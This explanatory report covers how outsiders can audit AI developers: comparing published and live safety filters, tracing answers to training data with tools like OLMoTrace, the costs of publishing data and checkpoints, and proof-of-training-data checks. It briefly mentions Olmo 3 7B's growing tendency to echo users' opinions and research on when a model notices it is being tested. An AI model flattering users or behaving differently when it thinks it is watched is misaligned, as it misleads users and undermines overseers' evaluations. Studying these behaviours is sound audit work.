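Published and deployed guardrails can differ for innocent reasons. OpenAI says the public Spec "may not include every detail" and covers the model, not the whole product, which also has monitoring and other layers. The Spec usually describes behaviour OpenAI is aiming for up to three months ahead, so a model that breaks a new rule may not have been trained on it yet. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong lesson, or one the model fails to apply in new situations. A company that releases a classifier may itself run a newer version, with a different threshold or other filters around it.

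An auditor could test for a mismatch by sending the same 500 requests to the published classifier and the live product. If the two disagreed on 1% of requests like these, she would have a 99% chance of finding at least one disagreement. A request that only the product blocks proves little, since another filter or the model itself may have stopped it. But if the published classifier blocks a request at its stated threshold and the product answers it, the company is using a different filter, a higher threshold or no filter. Perfect agreement would be good evidence that the product matched the published classifier that day, provided that the company hadn't recognised the auditor and treated her differently.

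System prompts are harder to check from outside. Asking the chatbot to recite its prompt is unreliable, because it may leave things out or make them up. A company could instead publish a hash of each live prompt in a dated log that its employees cannot edit. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the prompt. Readers could then check the published prompt against the log, though someone with access to the company's servers would still have to confirm that the log matched the prompts users got. Such a log would have preserved evidence of the change to Grok's prompt, even if the person responsible had not changed the public copy.

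Outsiders can't tell from a model's answers whether the developer really trained it on the safety data it published, because many different sets of examples could teach it to refuse the same requests. They would need to repeat part of the training or use cryptographic checks of the training run.

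## How can a model's answer be traced to its training data?

Anyone can download the training data of a fully open model, but most people can use it only if somebody has built a search tool for it. The data behind Olmo 2 32B, an earlier Ai2 model, comes to 4.6 trillion tokens, or about 18 terabytes of text. Few laptops could store that, and a program that read 500 megabytes a second would take about ten hours to search it for one phrase.

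Search tools can find where an answer's wording appears in the training data. Identifying which training examples caused the answer requires data attribution, which is much harder and less reliable.

### An index of every phrase

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that can count how often a phrase of any length appears in trillions of tokens. It uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the words that begin there.

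Suppose the whole corpus is "the cat saw the dog". A suffix is the text from any word to the end, so this corpus has five:

| Alphabetical rank | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | cat saw the dog |
| 2 | 5 | dog |
| 3 | 3 | saw the dog |
| 4 | 1 | the cat saw the dog |
| 5 | 4 | the dog |

The suffix array is the middle column: 2, 5, 3, 1, 4. The program doesn't store the suffixes because it can look them up in the original text. Suffixes that begin with the same phrase are next to each other, so the program only has to find the first and last. "The" begins the suffixes ranked 4 and 5, so it appears twice.

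To find them, the program looks at the middle of the list, works out which half the phrase must be in, and repeats. Each step halves what is left, so a list of a trillion entries takes about 40 steps.

The index takes up 7 bytes per token, two for the token and five for a position in the text. Liu and colleagues built one for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days, on a single machine with 128 processor cores. Counting a phrase's occurrences then took less than 20 milliseconds on average. They also published a search page for four open corpora, including the Pile and C4.

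### How OLMoTrace works

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extended this method to whole answers. Someone using an Olmo model on Ai2's website can press a button to highlight phrases in the answer that appear word for word in the model's training data, and see the documents that contain them. The tool runs after the model has finished, so it doesn't affect the answer. Chatbots that cite web pages, by contrast, usually look up the pages first and use them to write the answer.

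OLMoTrace has five steps:

1. It finds the maximal matching spans. A span is a run of consecutive tokens in the answer. It must appear in the training data, must not continue past the end of a sentence or line, and must not start or stop partway through a word. It also must not be part of a longer span that qualifies.
2. It keeps the most distinctive spans, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To choose them, it multiplies together the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training data, which gives the span unigram probability. Long spans and rare words have low probabilities.
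3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span, choosing ten at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans into one highlight, and passages from the same document into one entry.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that favours documents sharing many words, especially rare ones, with the user's question and the answer.

In the second step, for example, if "of" makes up 3% of all tokens and "the" makes up 5%, the phrase "of the" scores 0.0015. If a name has two tokens that each make up one in a million tokens, the name scores one in a trillion, so the tool would keep it.

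The first step takes the most computing. Answers in the team's tests averaged 458 tokens, and an answer of that length contains about 105,000 spans. Comparing every span with the whole corpus would take on the order of L²N steps, where L is the length of the answer and N is the size of the training data, both in tokens.

The tool avoids this by doing one search for each position in the answer, looking for all the text from that position to the end. The corpus almost never contains all of that text, but the search still ends at the place in the sorted list where the text would have been. One of the two suffixes on either side of that place must start with the longest match. Similarly, if a word is missing from a dictionary, the entry that shares the most opening letters with it is next to where the word would have been.

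Suppose a model trained on the toy corpus writes "the cat ran". A search for all three words ends just before "the cat saw the dog", and comparing the two gives the match "the cat". A search for "cat ran" gives "cat", which the tool drops because it is already part of "the cat". A search for "ran" gives nothing. The tool therefore needs one search per word to find every match, plus a second, quick lookup to collect all the places where a match appears.

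An answer of L tokens needs L searches of about log N steps each, which reduces the total to O(L log N) steps. For the average answer, this is about 458 × 42, or 19,000 steps, instead of nearly 500 quadrillion. The searches don't depend on one another, so the tool can run them at the same time.

The team splits the index into 12 parts and searches them all, which takes about 960 disk reads for each token of the answer, so disk speed is the main constraint. The system runs on a rented machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory and 40 terabytes of solid-state disk, and a second machine shares the disks. It doesn't need the expensive graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models. In tests on 98 conversations, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer to search 3.2 billion documents. Ai2 has since connected the tool to Olmo 3, as the programmer Simon Willison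 noted when he tried the model.

### What a match shows

Ai2 used OLMoTrace to find a mistake in its own data. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) explains that the 13-billion-weight Olmo 2 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. The team traced the false date to post-training examples and removed statements about cutoff dates from the data for the 32-billion-weight model. An outsider could have found the same examples and asked Ai2 to remove them.

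Most matches are less useful. An expert rated the documents for the 98 test conversations from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The top-ranked documents averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43, with fewer than half of the top five scoring 2 or more. The team then adjusted the settings, using GPT-4o as the judge, and GPT-4o's average rating for the top five rose from 1.28 to 1.50. A typical document was therefore still only loosely relevant.

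Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as the cause of an answer, or as evidence or citations for it. A model may have learned a fact from a paraphrase, which OLMoTrace cannot find. OLMoTrace also merges overlapping spans, which can produce a highlight that no single document contains in full. Ten documents with the same sentence may all be copies of one unreliable web page. Users can open a document and often follow a link to the original page, but they have to judge the source themselves.

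### Estimating what changed the model

Nobody could retrain a model without each of 3.2 billion documents in turn to see what difference each one made. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to modern neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from the finished model:

influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

- z is a training example, and q is the answer to explain.
- g(z) is the gradient of the model's loss on z. The loss measures how improbable the model finds a text. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, giving how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly.
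- g(q) is the same list for the answer. The ᵀ turns it on its side so that the multiplication gives a single number.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

A positive score means that, by this estimate, training on z made the answer more likely.

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, leaves out the Hessian and uses checkpoints instead. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes it as a weighted sum:

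TracIn(z, q) = η₁ g₁(z)·g₁(q) + η₂ g₂(z)·g₂(q) + … + η_K g_K(z)·g_K(q)

Here K is the number of checkpoints, and g₁, g₂ and so on are the gradients at each one. η is the learning rate at each checkpoint, which sets how far a training step moved the weights. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two gradients and adding the results. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on z would also have made q more likely.

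Suppose a model has only two weights and two saved checkpoints, and someone wants to know whether example A or example B had more influence on an answer. These are invented gradients:

| | Answer | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 (learning rate 0.1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Final checkpoint (learning rate 0.05) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |

With TracIn, A scores 0.1 × (2 + 2) + 0.05 × (6 + 0) = 0.7 and B scores 0.1 × (1 + 0) + 0.05 × (0 + 2) = 0.2, so A had more influence.

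The influence function uses only the final checkpoint. Suppose the Hessian's diagonal entries are 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, and its other entries are 0. Multiplying by its inverse then divides the first product by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. A scores 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 and B scores 2, so B had more influence. The Hessian lowers A's score because A affects only the first weight at the end of training, and the rest of the training data strongly constrains that weight. If a developer paid authors according to their influence, its choice of formula would determine who got more money.

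### Why attribution is expensive

A gradient has one number for each of the model's weights. For a model with 32 billion weights, storing one training example's gradient at two bytes per number would take 64 gigabytes, and the Hessian would have about 10²¹ entries. TracIn avoids the Hessian but requires the gradient of every training example at every checkpoint. Calculating gradients is most of the computation in training, so each checkpoint adds roughly as much computation as another pass through the corpus.

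Researchers therefore compress the gradients and approximate the Hessian. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied a method of this kind, TrackStar, to a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training data, the C4 corpus. They cut each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, but the index still took up 87 terabytes, compared with about 1.4 terabytes for an infini-gram index of C4.

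Apertus, with 70 billion weights, appears to be the largest model to which anyone has applied a reusable index of this kind. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compressed the gradients further and indexed 3.8 million of Apertus's fine-tuning examples. Its most accurate version used 1.3 terabytes and scored 1,000 answers in about 14 minutes. But the index did not cover pretraining data, which makes up most of the text a model is trained on. The C4 study covered pretraining data, but C4 has only about 3% as many tokens as Olmo 2's training data.

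Li and colleagues also checked their scores by retraining a small model on a set of only 1,024 examples. They removed 50 examples one at a time and retrained repeatedly. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was about 0.40, where 1 would be perfect. That is better than guessing, but it would be poor evidence in court that a particular document influenced an answer.

### Does attribution find the right documents?

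Chang and colleagues tested whether the passages that most influence a model's answer also state the relevant fact. BM25, which does not use the model, put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of facts, while TrackStar did so for 51.5%. They then trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. The text that supports an answer therefore often differs from the text that most affects the model.

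Some of the influential passages suggest that the model was guessing. It correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage TrackStar ranked highest was about a California professor with the same first name. The model may have associated the name with Ethiopia without having learned anything about the man. Other passages were noise, such as a podcast announcement retrieved for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

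Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Under the Influence*. They removed sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with other mentions of the rarer names, and trained a second model on what remained. They then looked only at facts that the original model had learned and the second had not. For these facts, at most 26% of the ten Wikipedia sentences that the tracing methods scored highest mentioned both names. For one method, 66% of the top ten Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the names. The methods did better on grammar, where up to 86% of the top ten contained the right construction.

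A low score doesn't always mean the method failed, because a model may learn something about Warsaw from sentences that never mention Poland. But the formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the loss, and developers normally stop before that. Removing one example can also change a model less than the random differences between two training runs do. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions could lead to unfair payments or "unwarranted blame". Their models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so larger ones may behave differently.

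Checking attributions by retraining took about 5,700 hours of GPU time in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar.

Attribution is more convincing for groups of documents, since one document rarely makes much difference in a large corpus. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) reports that scores for single documents in Olmo 3 7B's pretraining data were too noisy to show where its abilities came from. Adding the scores up by topic and format gave clearer results. Literature, for example, seemed to support the model's reasoning about social situations. Making the model forget influential topics such as literature lowered its score on the matching test more than making it forget randomly chosen documents from the same topics.

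Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning and surveyed 31 model developers for *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*. They concluded that developers were the main users of attribution and generally preferred attributions to groups of data. Single examples may be more informative in post-training, where datasets are much smaller. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that the company Goodfire had used Ai2's open data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual preference-training examples and then tested targeted fixes. Outsiders can try several attribution methods with free software that Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) released in *Bergson*.

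### Which tool suits whom?

| User | Question | Tool | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author or other rights holder | Is my work in the data? | Membership lookup | Taking "no match" as proof that it isn't |
| Researcher | How common is this phrase? | Corpus counts | Taking copies for independent sources |
| Ordinary user | Where does this wording appear? | OLMoTrace | Taking a match for a citation |
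| Developer or auditor | Which data should change? | Data attribution | Taking an estimate for proof of cause |

A membership lookup can work in two main ways. A developer could store a hash of every document and compare it with the hash of the author's file. This needs little storage and reveals nothing about other documents, but the match fails if even a comma differs. The developer could instead build a phrase index, which tolerates small differences between copies. A novelist could search it for a dozen distinctive sentences from different chapters. One match might come from a quotation in a review, but matches for nearly all of them would mean that the corpus probably contains the book. The Books3 search avoided the problem of differing copies by matching titles instead of text.

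Whether a lookup is enough depends on what the author wants. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that a blanket licence might pay authors without tracing each answer. An author who wants to build a reputation, however, needs credit in the answers. String matching could provide that credit for some facts, but not for an imitated writing style.

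Researchers mostly need to count how often a text appears in the training data. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), for instance, searched several corpora to support its argument that models had solved puzzles in invented languages without recalling the answers. Such counts are good evidence about a model trained on those corpora, but much weaker evidence about a model whose training data is secret.

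A phrase index can also expose private text. Infini-gram can list the tokens that follow a given phrase, so someone could enter "my phone number is" and read what comes next. A company that offered a lookup service for a secret corpus would have to disable this feature and refuse short searches. OLMoTrace's developers acknowledge that their tool makes personal, copyrighted and toxic text easier to find. The text in an open corpus is already public, but the tool cuts the time needed to find it from hours to seconds. People can also use it to find their own details just as quickly and ask for their removal.

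### Do people draw the right conclusions?

The OLMoTrace team measured the tool's speed and the relevance of its documents, but not whether users understood the results. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), adding citations to a chatbot's answer raised people's trust by 0.39 points on the study's rating scale. Random citations reduced that gain by 0.27 points, so people still seemed to trust answers with irrelevant citations slightly more than answers with none. A list of OLMoTrace documents could similarly raise trust among people who never open them.

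Presenting evidence more carefully may not be enough to change how people use a chatbot's answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched the claims in a chatbot's answers to evidence from research papers. The 26 participants trusted the chatbot less when they used the interface, but how much they relied on its answers did not change significantly. Participants had limited time to learn the interface, so this is weak evidence about people who use such a tool every day.

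OLMoTrace can find a match for a false statement that the model copied from a website, and no match for a true statement in new wording. Even information professionals can misread its results. *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, a guide from the library of HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, presents text without a match as a sign of a possible hallucination, meaning something the model made up.

Ai2 claimed in its launch announcement that the tool "provides the data traces required for AI governance, auditing, and regulation". Liu was more cautious, telling The AI Economy, "We're just showing you some associations". An auditor could still use those associations to choose documents for a retraining experiment.

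## How much storage and computing does publication take?

At late-2026 prices, Ai2 could store Olmo 3's training text and 500 checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model for less than $10,000 a year. Repeating that model's pretraining would cost an outsider more than $1.5 million. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for not publishing, but it limits what outsiders can do with a release.

### How large the files are

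Olmo 3's pretraining mix, at roughly six trillion tokens, should take up about 24 to 27 terabytes (TB, a trillion bytes) before compression. The lower figure assumes four characters per token and one byte per character. The higher figure is probably closer. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 8.14 trillion tokens of web pages in the pool the mix was drawn from came to 36.5 TB uncompressed, or 4.5 bytes per token. If the other sources are similar, the mix is about 27 TB and the whole pool about 42 TB. Ai2 distributes compressed files, so the downloads are smaller.

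The size of a checkpoint depends on how many bytes the developer keeps for each weight. The weight itself usually takes two bytes. Resuming training typically also requires a more precise four-byte copy of the weight and two running averages of four bytes each, for a total of 14 bytes per weight.

| | Weights only | With optimizer state |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint, 32 billion weights | 64 gigabytes (GB) | 448 GB |
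| 500 checkpoints, 32 billion weights | 32 TB | 224 TB |
| One checkpoint, 1 trillion weights | 2 TB | 14 TB |
| 500 checkpoints, 1 trillion weights | 1,000 TB | 7,000 TB |

For the larger Olmo 3 model, 500 checkpoints would mean one for every 11 billion tokens of pretraining. The rule of two bytes per weight matches real files well. *ULPack* (Srinivasan Ashok, 2026) lists a checkpoint of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, at about 353 GB, close to the 352 GB expected from the rule. But some developers store weights at higher precision. Ai2 released an earlier model, OLMo 7B, with four bytes per weight, which doubled the size of every checkpoint.

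### What hosting costs

Storage prices differ by a factor of about two. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* lists extra public storage at $12 per TB per month, or $10 for customers who buy 50 TB. According to Cloudflare's *Updates to R2 pricing in 2027* (2026), that company charges $15 and will charge $18.50 from 2027. Amazon's standard storage costs about $23, according to Filebase's *AWS S3 Pricing in 2026*. The following estimates use the prices of Hugging Face and Amazon and ignore discounts for large customers:

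| What the developer stores | Size | Yearly cost at $12 | Yearly cost at $23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3's pretraining mix | 27 TB | $3,900 | $7,500 |
| 500 checkpoints, 32 billion weights | 32 TB | $4,600 | $8,800 |
| The same with optimizer state | 224 TB | $32,000 | $62,000 |
| 500 checkpoints, 1 trillion weights | 1,000 TB | $144,000 | $276,000 |
| The same with optimizer state | 7,000 TB | $1 million | $1.9 million |

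Downloads can cost more than storage, depending on the host. Amazon's list price for downloads starts at $90 per TB and falls to $50 for heavy use, so a single download of the uncompressed mix would cost Ai2 about $2,300, and a hundred would cost well over $100,000. The French company Clever Cloud charges €10 per TB (Guillemet 2026, *Cellar*), so a hundred downloads would cost €27,000. Cloudflare charges nothing for downloads, so a developer that cites download fees as its reason for not publishing could probably avoid them by switching hosts.

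These bills are likely to rise. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reported in September that hard drives and solid-state drives had both doubled in price because AI data centres were buying so many. The storage company NetApp then raised its prices for hard-drive systems by up to 40% (Kovar, 2026, *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent*).

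### Storage against the cost of training

Training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, a high-end type of GPU. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million:

56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 GPUs × $2 = $2.75 million

Pretraining, midtraining and long-context extension took about 47 of the 56 days, and post-training took about nine. The total excludes the team's research on smaller models to develop the recipe. It also excludes the extra 21 days on 224 GPUs that turned the model into Olmo 3.1 Think, which would cost about $226,000 at the same rate.

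Storing the data mix and 500 sets of weights for a year would cost about $8,500 at Hugging Face's price, or 0.3% of the training bill. Adding the optimizer state would raise the cost to about $36,000, or 1.3%.

Checkpoints take up about the same share of a developer's budget for a bigger model of the same design, trained on the same amount of text, because storage and computing both grow with the number of weights. The share rises for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Instella-MoE, which Liu and colleagues released with six checkpoints, has 16 billion weights but uses 2.8 billion at a time. Its developer must store all 16 billion, but the computing is closer to that of a model with 2.8 billion, so checkpoints would take up nearly six times as large a share of the budget. Storing 500 checkpoints with optimizer state for a year would take about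 7%, which anyone who could pay for the training could still afford.

A company that trains trillion-weight models could easily pay $1 million a year to host 7,000 TB. A university could probably find $8,500 to host the smaller release, Olmo 3's mix and weights, for one year, but it would need the money every year, and research grants end. Researchers were still using Pythia in 2026, three years after its release. Hosting Olmo 3's mix and weights for ten years would cost about $85,000 if prices stayed the same.

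Free hosting helps, but nobody guarantees it. Hugging Face describes its free public storage as "best-effort", and its *Changelog* (2026) announced paid add-ons for public storage in February 2026. The company gives some storage grants to open projects, case by case, and asks for evidence such as downloads and citations. Such evidence is a sensible way to choose popular models but a poor test for an audit archive, because a checkpoint that two investigators need once, five years after release, will not have many downloads or citations. The company's largest contracts also stop at 1,000 TB, which is just enough for the weights of 500 checkpoints with a trillion weights each, without any optimizer state.

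### What it costs to use a release

Inspecting a few checkpoints or documents takes very little storage or computing. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B* explains that each checkpoint's name gives its training stage and step, so a researcher can download only the one from step 10,000, for example. According to Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, the web pages in the pool are sorted into folders by topic and quality, and a program can read the documents one by one without saving the whole collection.

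Working with all of the published material is harder. At one gigabit per second, downloading 27 TB would take two and a half days, 224 TB three weeks, and 7,000 TB almost two years. A phrase index of Olmo 3's mix would need about 42 TB at seven bytes per token, preferably on fast disks. OLMoTrace already uses 40 TB of fast disks.

Running a checkpoint is affordable for most research groups. The 64 GB of weights just fit on one H100, which has 80 GB of memory. If a test took an hour per checkpoint, running it on all 500 would cost about $1,000 at $2 per hour. Researchers with smaller machines can load the weights at one byte each, which halves the memory needed but slightly alters the model they are testing.

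Retraining is where the money goes. Ettinger and colleagues report that each GPU processed 7,700 tokens per second for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 and 1,960 for the 32-billion-weight one. Dividing the number of tokens by these speeds gives a rough price for most of the experiments an auditor might want:

| Experiment | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the 7-billion-weight model's midtraining | 3,600 | $7,200 |
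| Repeat one imitation-stage run of the 32-billion-weight model | 9,200 | $18,000 |
| Repeat one of its two midtraining runs | 14,200 | $28,000 |
| Repeat the last 7% of its pretraining | 54,600 | $109,000 |
| Repeat all pretraining of the 7-billion-weight model | 214,000 | $428,000 |
| Repeat all pretraining of the 32-billion-weight model | 779,000 | $1.56 million |

The figure for the imitation stage comes from the time the Olmo team spent on it, 36 hours on 256 GPUs. The other figures assume that nothing goes wrong, but the team's pretraining of the larger model used about 25% more GPU-hours than its speed implies because of crashes and other engineering problems. An auditor may also need several runs with different random seeds to be sure of a result, and making a run exactly reproducible can take about five times as much computing.

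A well-funded university group could run the first three experiments, but almost none could run the last two, which seriously limits audits of pretraining. For example, suppose someone suspects that a filter applied at the start of training made a model worse at a language. She cannot test this on the full model by branching from a late checkpoint. She would have to train a smaller model from the beginning and argue that the result also holds for the full one.

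### Keeping fewer checkpoints

The simplest way to save space is to keep fewer checkpoints, and several projects do. Xu and colleagues published only the "major" intermediate checkpoints from Apertus 1.5's pretraining. Keeping 100 checkpoints of a 32-billion-weight model instead of 500 would cut storage from 32 TB to 6.4 TB. But researchers could then date a sudden change in behaviour only to within 55 billion tokens, instead of 11 billion.

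A developer loses less information by saving checkpoints close together at the start of each training stage and further apart afterwards, as the Pythia team did in pretraining, than with even spacing. Much of the change that researchers have found in open models came early in a stage, such as the bias in Olmo 2 1B that formed in the first 7% of pretraining. But the developer has to guess in advance where the interesting changes will be.

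A developer could also publish the weights of every checkpoint but the optimizer state of only every tenth. For a 32-billion-weight model with 500 checkpoints, that would take about 51 TB instead of 224 TB. Anyone could still query all 500 checkpoints. Someone who needed to branch from a checkpoint without optimizer state would have to retrain up to it from the last checkpoint that had one, which would cost at most $28,000. This seems the best compromise for a developer with a limited budget, since few people will ever need to branch from one exact step.

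Outsiders can sometimes produce missing checkpoints themselves. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* describes how researchers re-ran the first 100 steps of Olmo 3 Think 32B's imitation stage, using Ai2's data in its original order, and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps. They wanted to see when the model begins to remark that it is being tested. They could do this only because Ai2 had published the data and the recipe as well as the weights.

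Some gaps in what developers publish are accidental. Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* notes that a "checkpointing issue" left only the final few checkpoints of that model's reward stage available for release. Nobody can now see directly how the model changed earlier in that stage, although an outsider with enough GPUs could try to repeat the stage.

### Making the files smaller

Neighbouring checkpoints are very similar, so a developer can save space by storing the differences between them. Srinivasan Ashok's program, ULPack, works as follows:

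1. It stores the first checkpoint in full.
2. For each weight in the next checkpoint, it counts how many representable numbers lie between the old value and the new one. A small change gives a small count.
3. It predicts the likely size of the change from the size of the old weight, and gives the likeliest sizes the shortest codes.
4. To recover a checkpoint, it starts from the previous one and applies the changes.

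The recovered files are byte-for-byte identical to the originals. In tests on pretraining checkpoints, the compressed files averaged between 47% and 79% of their original size, depending on the model. BLOOM's were 51%, though Srinivasan Ashok tested only one part of that model. Files from late in training, when the weights change less, compress better. Checkpoints that are further apart compress worse, so wider spacing reduces the savings from compression.

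If Olmo 3's checkpoints compressed as well as BLOOM's, 500 sets of weights would take up about 16 TB instead of 32. However, to open the last checkpoint, a user would need to rebuild the 499 before it, which would take between 16 and 30 hours at the speeds ULPack reached on a modest GPU. A damaged file would also corrupt every checkpoint after it. Storing every fiftieth checkpoint in full would cut the wait to three hours at most and add only about 0.3 TB.

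Checkpoints from training with rewards compress much better, because this training changes the weights very little. On one such run of a small Olmo 2 model, ULPack shrank the checkpoints to about 4% of their original size. If checkpoints of a 32-billion-weight model compressed as well, 100 of them from its reward stage would take up about 0.35 TB, which fits on a laptop. Storage costs are therefore a poor reason for developers to publish only one checkpoint from this stage. The stage is also worth watching because Olmo 3 7B's tendency to echo users' opinions grew more there than in its preference stage.

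Srinivasan Ashok did not test optimizer state, which makes up most of a full checkpoint. *BitSnap* (2025) describes a method that halves the optimizer state by replacing each number with the nearest of a small set of values, and cuts the weights to a sixteenth of their size by storing only the changes between checkpoints. Kim and Belyaev (2025), in *An Efficient Compression of Deep Neural Network Checkpoints*, also round numbers and drop some, and report that training recovers almost without loss. That is good enough for a developer restarting after a crash, but less suitable for an auditor, because a branch from an altered optimizer state may drift from the original run.

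### Smaller samples and other people's copies

For text, the main remedy is a sample. Ai2's sample of the pretraining mix has 157 billion tokens, which would take up about 0.7 TB. Its balance of sources is nearly the same, with web pages making up 77% of the sample and 76% of the full mix. Training a 7-billion-weight model from scratch would cost about $11,000 on the sample, compared with $428,000 on the full mix. That would be useful for testing a filter or a blend of topics. But the sample has less than 3% of the tokens, so a document that appears once in the full mix has about a 1 in 38 chance of being in it, assuming Ai2 chose at random.

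Developers can also link to data that somebody else hosts. Ai2's repository for the Olmo 3 pool contains only the web pages and academic PDFs, which make up 98% of the tokens. For the rest, it links to other repositories, including Hugging Face's copies of the computer code and mathematical web pages and another organisation's copy of the scientific papers. The Apertus team publishes a list of the openly downloadable datasets it used, with their versions and licences. Linking avoids storing the same files twice, but part of the evidence then depends on organisations that never promised to keep it. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing a hash of each file, so that anyone who found another copy could check that it matched the original.

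### Bringing the auditor to the data

Sending 27 TB to every interested researcher is wasteful when they could all work on one copy. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, doesn't charge for moving files from its storage to its rented computers in the same region. A developer that stored its data there could let auditors work on it without download charges, but the auditors would have to rent computers from Amazon in that region.

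A university can keep a shared copy of the training data on its own machines, so it needs to download the data only once. University of Washington's *olmo mix 1124* describes such a copy of the Olmo 2 training data on one of the university's research clusters, where users can read it directly. People elsewhere don't benefit, and if Ai2 removed someone's private details from the original, staff would have to update the copy by hand.

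Sharing data doesn't reduce the computing needed for retraining, and public computing could make the most difference there. Switzerland has already trained a fully open model, Apertus 1.0, on Alps, a public supercomputer at its national centre. Audits need far less computing than retraining a whole model. On a cluster the size of Ai2's, repeating the midtraining of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 would take about three and a half hours, and one midtraining run of the larger model would take about 14 hours.

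Grants are hard to rely on for audits because researchers usually have to apply months ahead and promise something new. A proposal to repeat part of somebody else's training run to check whether they told the truth about it might not compete well. A public computing centre that wanted to support audits would probably have to set time aside for them and let auditors claim it quickly when a problem came to light.

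## How can outsiders verify that the published data produced the model?

A developer could publish a clean corpus but also train its model on other data, such as pirated books or private messages. People who read the published files would not notice, just as they couldn't tell whether a summary filed under California's or the EU's law was false. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, gives the example of a developer that trains first on text it scraped privately and then on the trust's data.

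An auditor therefore has to check that the developer used the data it disclosed and that it used nothing else. Shen and colleagues call these precision and recall. Precision is easier to check because the auditor has the documents. She can compare the probabilities the model assigns to them with those it assigns to similar documents that were not in the training data. A single document has only a faint effect, as the experiment with Olmo 2 1B showed, but the average over thousands of documents is much clearer.

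To check whether the published data is complete, an outsider would have to look for traces of documents she has never seen. If she suspects that the developer used a particular book, she can test the model on it, but she can't list everything the developer might have used. She therefore needs evidence about the training run as well as the finished model.

### Checking the record of a training run

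Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to prove that someone had really trained a model. They wanted to help owners of stolen models prove ownership, and to help people who outsource training check the work. The method has four steps:

1. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints. It also records which documents went into each step, a hash of those documents, and settings such as the learning rate.
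2. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
3. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks out the largest moves, because a forged record is likely to contain big jumps.
4. For each of these, she loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training on the recorded documents and compares her result with the later checkpoint. She accepts it if the difference is below a set tolerance.

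This should catch a thief who has only the final weights and must invent a training history. But Jia and colleagues did not design it to show that the list of documents is complete. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, also found that forgers can pass the checks with less computation than training takes, partly because the verifier must allow some difference between her weights and the developer's.

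Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out to verify the data. In their method, called proof-of-training-data, the developer gives the verifier its data, code and checkpoints, and three checks follow:

1. **The seed.** The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a number of its choice, and hashes the result. This final hash determines both the random starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character of one document would give different starting weights and an unrelated order, so a developer can't easily train a model first and invent a matching dataset afterwards.
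2. **Short-term memory.** A model remembers text best just after training on it. The verifier calculates a score for a sample of documents at several checkpoints: the model's average loss on text it never trained on, minus its loss on the document. The score should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document.
3. **Retraining.** The verifier looks for unusual jumps in the weights and repeats the training around them.

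With a 1% sample of the data, the first two checks used about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The team tested the method mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. It exposed a record that joined two different training runs and another with invented checkpoints. It could also flag stretches of training where the developer had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used. A developer that had secretly trained on scraped text first would have to fake the start of its record, which would probably leave a visible join.

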